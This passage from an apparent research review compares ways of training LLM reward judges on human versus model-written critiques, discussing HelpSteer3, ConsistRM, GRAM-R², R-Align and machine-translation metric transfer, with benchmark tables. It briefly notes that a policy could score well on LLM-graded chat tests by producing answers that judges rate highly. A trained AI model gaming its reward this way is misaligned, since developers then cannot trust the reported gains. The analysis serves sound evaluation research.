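RM-NLHF and EnGRICH directly compare a judge's reasons with human reasons only on HelpSteer3's validation pairs. On other data, the evidence about their critiques is indirect, such as whether an editor could use them to improve an answer. A judge could name the right faults on HelpSteer3 but revert to vague praise when assessing a legal letter, and its accuracy on other benchmarks might not reveal this.

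### Other languages and cultures

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that preferences differ between regions and cultures and that HelpSteer3's critiques may not transfer to data reflecting those differences. One of their examples shows how this could happen. A user asks for a comforting message to a friend who has lost a job, and one answer says that everything happens for a reason. The human critic calls this "toxic positivity". Someone from a community where people often comfort each other this way might prefer that answer, but a judge rewarded for repeating the critic's objection would learn to mark it down.

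Readers are less likely to disagree about a factual error than about tone. If this is right, critiques of arithmetic or broken code should transfer better to other datasets than critiques of tone, and the strong results on JudgeBench would poorly predict how well a judge evaluates condolence messages.

Results on WPB, which tests writing preferences across cultures, were mixed. The critique reward raised the 7B judge's accuracy from 53.3% to 55.2%, but the 32B judge trained with RM-NLHF scored 61.8%, below the 63.9% of the model it started from. RM-R1 and RRM, which started from the same 32B model and learned from outcomes, also scored below it, at 63.7% and 62.8%. Preference training in general may therefore make a capable model less accurate on some writing preferences, but without the score of an outcome-only judge trained on the same data, we can't tell whether critiques reduce or worsen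 this effect.

There is even less evidence on whether critiques help in languages other than English. Li and colleagues' 12,000 critiqued pairs include 1,931 multilingual pairs from HelpSteer3. But their accuracy on HelpSteer3 combines 190 multilingual test pairs with 1,097 others, so it could rise by two points even if critiques helped only in English and code.

### A similar problem in machine translation

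Researchers in machine translation have studied a related question with much more data. They train some automatic metrics to score translations using people's judgments. In the most detailed kind of judgment, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error in a translation and give its category and severity. According to *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024), a major error usually counts 5 points, a minor one 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1. The points are added up, so a higher total means a worse translation.

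Most of these judgments come from an annual competition, the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), and concern text such as news and conversation. To test whether metrics trained on them work on other kinds of text, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues asked linguists with medical experience to judge biomedical translations, and collected about 25,000 new judgments (*Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, 2024).

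They measured how well each metric agreed with people using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 0.28 means the metric and the people agree on which of two translations is better about 64% of the time, if there are no ties. The baseline was a set of simple metrics that count the words or characters a translation shares with a reference translation. Metrics trained on WMT judgments beat this baseline by much less on biomedical text than on WMT text, and some fell below it. Metrics that apply a fixed calculation to a language model's output, with no training on human judgments, showed no such drop. The drop was very large for metrics that ask a large language model to score the translation, but the researchers don't know what data those models were trained on.

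Transfer was mixed for COMET, a trained metric. Zouhar and colleagues retrained it with different amounts of WMT data, using people's overall quality scores, their MQM error scores, or both.

| Human judgments used, one pass each | τ on WMT text | τ on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.071 |
| Error scores | 0.285 | 0.234 |
| Overall scores | 0.324 | 0.282 |
| Overall scores, then error scores | 0.333 | 0.280 |

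Training COMET on human judgments of WMT text improved it almost as much on biomedical text as on WMT text. COMET was still the best metric on biomedical text, but its lead was smaller because the simple metrics work better there. The word "struggle" in the paper's title therefore refers to this smaller lead, not to a failure to learn anything that transfers.

Adding error scores after overall scores raised τ by 0.009 on WMT text but did not change it on biomedical text. EnGRICH's frozen list-writer showed roughly the same pattern, with more detailed feedback helping only on familiar data. The gap between WMT and biomedical text may be partly due to the types of error in each. Accuracy errors made up 44% of the errors in the WMT data but only 18% in the biomedical data, where fluency errors were far more common.

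Adding 1,000 judgments of biomedical translations raised COMET's τ on biomedical translations from 0.287 to 0.313. Adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328, so the first 1,000 brought more than 60% of the improvement.

The comparison has limits. COMET is trained only on total scores, which are the same for one major error as for five minor ones, whereas a judge trained on critiques learns which fault the annotator found. COMET also has almost no scoring ability before it is trained on human judgments, while a modern judge starts out fairly accurate. Finally, Zouhar and colleagues tested only one new domain.

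Even so, the gains from adding biomedical judgments suggest that developers whose data differs from HelpSteer3 could collect perhaps a thousand critiques on their own data and add them to the HelpSteer3 critiques. Neither RM-NLHF nor EnGRICH included critiques from a second dataset, so their results don't show whether critiques would bring the same early gains as translation judgments did.

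## Can critiques written by models replace human ones?

A language model can criticize two answers far more cheaply than a person can. Under the assumptions used earlier, the cheapest human critiques for 12,000 pairs cost $36,000. A model would read about 1,500 tokens per pair and write perhaps 1,000 more. Wang and colleagues list gemini-2.5-pro at $15 per million tokens in the RM-NLHF paper, so its critiques would cost about $450. They would still be much cheaper if the model used ten times as many tokens to reason before writing. The saving is only worthwhile if a judge learns about as much from the model's reasons as from a person's.

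Researchers tried model-written critiques before they had many human ones. Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, had language models criticize each answer and gave the critiques to a reward model as extra input. Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, trained one model to criticize an answer and then score it. Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, trained a model called Critic-RM on its own critiques after filtering out those that conflicted with the preference labels. They reported accuracy gains of 3.7% to 7.3%. All three methods still relied on preference labels.

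### Learning from agreement

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, trained judges with a reward that uses neither human reasons nor human labels. The judge writes eight outputs for a pair, and each verdict counts as −1 for Response 1 or +1 for Response 2. The training program then makes up its own label from these verdicts and from the labels it gave the same pair on earlier passes through the data:

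new label = sign(average of current verdicts + average of earlier labels)

Suppose five verdicts favor Response 1 (−1 each) and three favor Response 2 (+1 each), for an average of −0.25. Three of the four earlier labels favored Response 2, so they average +0.5. The sum is +0.25, so Response 2 wins, and the three verdicts for it get the positive reward even though they were the minority.

An embedding model also measures how similar the eight critiques are to one another. Those most similar to the rest receive a bonus of 0.1 if their verdict matches the new label.

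Across four starting models, these judges beat judges trained on the true labels by 1.0 to 1.6 points, averaged over five benchmarks. The bonus for similar critiques added 0.7 points with Qwen3-4B and 1.3 with Qwen3-8B. When the researchers gave a bonus to the least similar critiques, Qwen3-4B's average over two benchmarks fell by 2.4 points.

The researchers did use human labels to choose the training data. They dropped every HelpSteer3 pair on which the untrained judge was right eight times out of eight, which left 13,236 pairs for Qwen3-4B. They also report that the accuracy of the made-up labels rose from 80% at the start to 91.5% by step 320, which is surprisingly high for pairs on which the judge is known to make mistakes.

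Agreement among critiques doesn't make them right. If most of the eight praise a bulleted list, the bonus strengthens that habit. In one of the paper's examples, the verdict improves without the reasons improving much. A user asks whether "the NHI", a national health insurance scheme, works from the top down or the bottom up. The losing answer was that Taiwan's scheme is bottom-up because people pay premiums into it, which is not what the term means. The untrained judge preferred this answer. The trained judge preferred the other one but still called this one accurate. Liang and colleagues tested the judges' verdicts but did not compare their critiques with human ones.

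### Explaining a known label

A model has an easier task if it knows which answer people preferred and only has to explain why. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) trained such an explainer in *GRAM-R²*. They present their method as a way to avoid paying for written reasons, but the explainer learned from human ones. They trained it on the roughly 40,500 pairs in HelpSteer3 and the annotators' comments, which GPT-4o had merged into one text per pair.

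The explainer then wrote reasons for a million pairs that had only labels, and for 1.5 million pairs that the judge had labeled itself. It wrote four explanations for each pair, and a formula picked the most specific one:

score = −ln P(explanation given the pair and label) / ln P(explanation alone)

Vague praise is almost as likely without the pair as with it. If its log-probability is −45 with the pair and −50 without, it scores −0.9. A specific explanation with log-probabilities of −60 and −100 scores higher, at −0.6, because it would be very unlikely for any other pair.

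The judge learned to write reasons before its verdict by imitating the explainer's, and was trained last on HelpSteer3's human reasons. It started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, while a version trained without reasons scored 80.4%. When the judge, instead of the explainer, wrote the reasons for the unlabeled pairs, it scored 84.1%.

A smaller version scored much lower in an independent test. Wang and colleagues report 83.8% on RM-Bench for their 3-billion-parameter judge, but Li and colleagues measured 64.2% when they ran it for the EnGRICH paper. The two papers report nearly the same score for a 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge, 81.5% and 81.1%, so they probably scored the benchmark similarly. A mismatch in prompt format could still explain the gap, but the high scores need confirmation.

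The GRAM-R² paper also comes closest to comparing human and model-written reasons on the same pairs. The researchers had six models explain 100,000 labeled pairs. They only prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, but trained the other four on HelpSteer3's human comments. They then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a judge on each set of explanations.

| Explainer | Trained on human comments | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
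|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 64.7 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 69.3 | 68.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 72.6 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 74.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 74.8 | 74.4 |

Every explainer that learned from human comments beat the two that did not, even though one of those two, DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters and the smallest of the four has 8 billion. This suggests that a fairly small set of human reasons can improve explanations for a much larger set of pairs.

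But the explainers differ in more than their exposure to human comments, and the table has no untrained version of the Qwen or Llama explainers. The judge might also learn more easily from some explanations because of their style. The judge started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the Llama explainer beat the Qwen explainer of the same size by 3.3 points on RM-Bench. That gap is about half of the Llama explainer's lead over DeepSeek-R1, so familiar wording could account for a good part of that lead.

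### R-Align's training method

RM-NLHF rewards a judge when its critique agrees with a human one. In R-Align, Lai and colleagues used critiques from Gemini-3-Pro as the reference instead. Their training pairs came from HelpSteer3 and from three datasets that have only preference labels: Skywork, which is general, one for code and one for mathematics.

Gemini-3-Pro wrote these references in the same two ways as for the benchmark. Where the data had only a label, it wrote a justification for that label. For HelpSteer3, it merged the annotators' reasons, so those references contain human judgement reworded by a model. It was told to treat the annotators' findings as true and, when they disagreed, to side with anyone who had found an objective error.

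Using Gemini-3-Pro to grade every critique during training would have cost too much, so the researchers looked for an open model whose grades agreed with Gemini's. They chose GPT-OSS-120B, from OpenAI, to apply the same check. The reward is strict:

reward = 1 if the verdict is right and the critique passes, and 0 otherwise

A correct verdict with the wrong reason gets no reward, just like a wrong verdict. The comparison judges started from the same models and used the same pairs and settings, but learned from the outcome reward. The table gives label accuracy and spurious correctness (the share of correct verdicts whose critique fails the check), both in percent.

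| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, HelpSteer3 | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | Spurious, RewardBench 2 | Accuracy, PPE-Preference | Spurious, PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, outcome reward | 72.9 | 44.6 | 89.2 | 25.9 | 63.7 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 89.8 | 21.7 | 63.6 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, outcome reward | 75.5 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 29.0 | 65.7 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 92.0 | 14.6 | 65.7 | 26.9 |

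Spurious correctness fell in every case. With Qwen3-14B, it fell by more than a third on HelpSteer3 and by about half on RewardBench 2. Some of this drop is unsurprising, because Gemini-3-Pro wrote the references for both the training and test pairs, and the judge was trained to match Gemini's references.

Accuracy changed much less. It rose by 3.9 points with Qwen3-14B on RewardBench 2. In the other five cases it moved by less than a point, and on PPE-Preference it didn't rise. Judges trained with human critiques gained two to three points on HelpSteer3 in some experiments, but they started from other models and used other data, so we can't conclude much from this about which kind of critique is better.

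The policies improved more clearly. Lai and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-8B with each judge, using the procedure described earlier. The averages below cover eight tests, four of which are also shown separately: Arena-Hard v2 and WildBench for chat, AIME 2025 for competition mathematics, and IFBench for following instructions.

| Judge used to train the policy | Average | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | AIME 2025 | IFBench |
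|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 26.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome reward | 57.6 | 53.1 | 84.3 | 58.3 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 59.7 | 59.5 | 89.2 | 64.2 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, outcome reward | 59.4 | 55.9 | 88.1 | 64.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 61.7 | 60.2 | 92.6 | 67.2 | 31.6 |

R-Align beat the outcome reward by 2.1 points with the smaller judge and 2.3 with the larger one. Unlike the case of the policy that collapsed, this comparison is controlled, because the two judges of each size differ only in the reward they were trained on. The results support the claim that a judge with better reasons trains a better policy, even when its verdicts are hardly more accurate.

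Most of the gain comes from the two chat tests, though, and language models grade both. A policy can do well on them by learning to produce answers that language models rate highly, and a judge trained to reason like Gemini-3-Pro could well reward such answers. The mathematics results are somewhat reassuring because the answers are either right or wrong. Policy training lowered the AIME 2025 score in all four runs, but by less with the R-Align judges.

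R-Align also did not train separate judges on the merged human reasons and on Gemini's own explanations, so it is unknown how much the annotators contributed to the gains.

### How model-written references can mislead

Giving a model the label ensures that its critique supports the preferred answer, but the critique may not give the real reason for the preference. On PPE-Preference, which consists of votes by chatbot users, Gemini-3-Pro's verdicts without the label matched it only 62.7% of the time. So for more than a third of the pairs, its reference critique supported an answer that it did not choose when judging without the label, compared with 8% on RewardBench 2.

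R-Align's instructions required Gemini-3-Pro to look first for important differences, such as errors of fact. If it found none, it had to justify the label by minor factors, such as tone, brevity or formatting. That is reasonable when formatting did decide the user's vote. But if the user had a reason that the model missed, or clicked the wrong button, the reference critique wrongly attributes the vote to formatting. A judge rewarded for matching that critique would learn the kind of shortcut that critiques are supposed to prevent. Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed that people can also defend choices they didn't make, but R-Align's instructions require the model to do this whenever it disagrees with the label.

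The benchmark results are also partly circular, since Gemini-3-Pro wrote the references, graded the critiques and came out best. Its rate of spurious correctness was about half that of the runner-up, GPT-5-thinking, on HelpSteer3, but less than a quarter on PPE-Preference, where the references contain no human reasons. If Gemini-3-Pro favors its own way of reasoning, it would have a wider lead on references it wrote alone. But the lead wasn't wider on RewardBench 2, which also has purely model-written references, and where its rate was again half of GPT-5-thinking's.

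Bias could also extend to other models. GPT-5-thinking, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-Sonnet-4.5-thinking all failed the check on about 12% of their correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, but 7% to 9% on PPE-Preference. Weaker judges, such as Qwen3-8B, failed about equally often on both. The two datasets contain different prompts, which may fully explain the gap. But strong models may also share standards for a good answer that human annotators only partly share. Their reasons would then match one another's more easily than people's, and a low rate of spurious correctness would partly measure agreement among models.

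### Grading a critique with and without a human reference

The best evidence that human critiques help comes from 49 critiques that Wang and colleagues graded by hand to check RM-NLHF's scoring rule. They also had three language models grade the same critiques. In one version, the models were given only the prompt, the answers and the judge's critique. In another, they compared the key arguments in the judge's critique with those in the human one. The table shows how often each model's grades matched the researchers'.

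| Grader | Without a human critique | With the human critique's key arguments |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 13 of 49 (27%) | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| gpt-5-mini | 24 of 49 (49%) | 42 of 49 (86%) |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 36 of 49 (73%) | 45 of 49 (92%) |

With only 49 critiques, each percentage is uncertain by 10 points or more. The true rate for gpt-5-mini could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 63% without the human critique and from 73% to 93% with it. For gemini-2.5-pro, the ranges are 60% to 84% and 81% to 97%, which overlap slightly. But each model graded the same critiques both times, so the comparison is more reliable than the separate ranges suggest. Even under the least favorable assumption about which critiques gemini-2.5-pro got right each time, a gap of nine or more critiques would occur by chance only about one time in twenty. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap for gpt-5-mini.

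The cause of the improvement is less clear. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so gpt-4o-mini's 27% points to a systematic error, most likely approving any critique that sounds plausible. The researchers don't report how many of the 49 critiques were correct. If gpt-4o-mini approved all of them, only 13 were correct, and a grader that rejected every critique would have been right 36 times, as often as gemini-2.5-pro without help. In that case, a stricter prompt alone might have closed much of the gap.

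The two prompts differed in strictness. The one without the human critique asked only whether the judge's critique was accurate, so a critique that made a true but trivial point would pass, although the researchers treat such critiques as flawed elsewhere in the paper. The one with the human critique told the grader to count only reasons strong enough to decide the choice. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the stricter instructions rather than the human critique itself.

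The test also doesn't show that the reference has to be human, because it compared a human reference only with no reference. R-Align's search for a training grader suggests that a model-written reference can help too. When GPT-OSS-120B reached the correct verdict on PPE-Preference, its own critique failed the check 40.7% of the time. Yet when it graded critiques against a reference written by Gemini-3-Pro, its grades agreed fairly well with Gemini's (an F1 of 0.84). Recognizing the right reason in a critique seems much easier than finding it.

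### Do stronger models still need human reasons?

In the 49-example test, the human critique increased the number of correct grades by 23 for gpt-4o-mini, 18 for gpt-5-mini and 9 for gemini-2.5-pro. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but a grader that can find the decisive flaw itself gains less from being shown it. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human critique supervision "may not be necessary" and call for more research.

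Strong models also do well as judges without any training on critiques. In the RM-NLHF paper, OpenAI's GPT-5 averages 74.6% over the seven benchmarks with only a prompt, while the best judge trained with human critiques, a 32-billion-parameter model, averages 73.0%. A developer who can afford to run GPT-5 as a judge might not need to train one, and a developer who wants a smaller judge could train it on GPT-5's critiques.

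However, more capable models do not always match people's preferences better. On PPE-Preference, Gemini-3-Pro agreed with users' votes 62.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the older Gemini-2.5-Pro. GPT-5-thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5-chat, its quicker version. Users may have voted for style that a careful judge ignores. Either way, a model can't work out the reasons for their votes just by checking the answers more carefully, because those reasons depend on the users.

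Model-written critiques therefore look most promising when the preference depends on an error that anyone could check, such as a function that fails or a wrong date. A strong model may well find more of these errors than an annotator with ten minutes. There is a stronger case for asking people when the preference depends on taste. In the earlier example of a message to a friend who has lost a job, the human critic objected to being told that everything happens for a reason. A model can predict that objection from what people have written elsewhere, but only the people concerned can confirm that they share it.

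In most of these methods, a model rewrites the human critiques before a judge learns from them, so the choice is also not strictly between human and model critiques. GPT-4o merged the annotators' comments for GRAM-R², Gemini-3-Pro did so for R-Align, and Qwen3.7-Max turned them into lists of points for EnGRICH. RM-NLHF instead compares the judge's critique with the annotators' own words, and in the re-run by Li and colleagues it did no better than the outcome reward. Some of the benefit credited to human critiques may therefore come from the models' rewriting.
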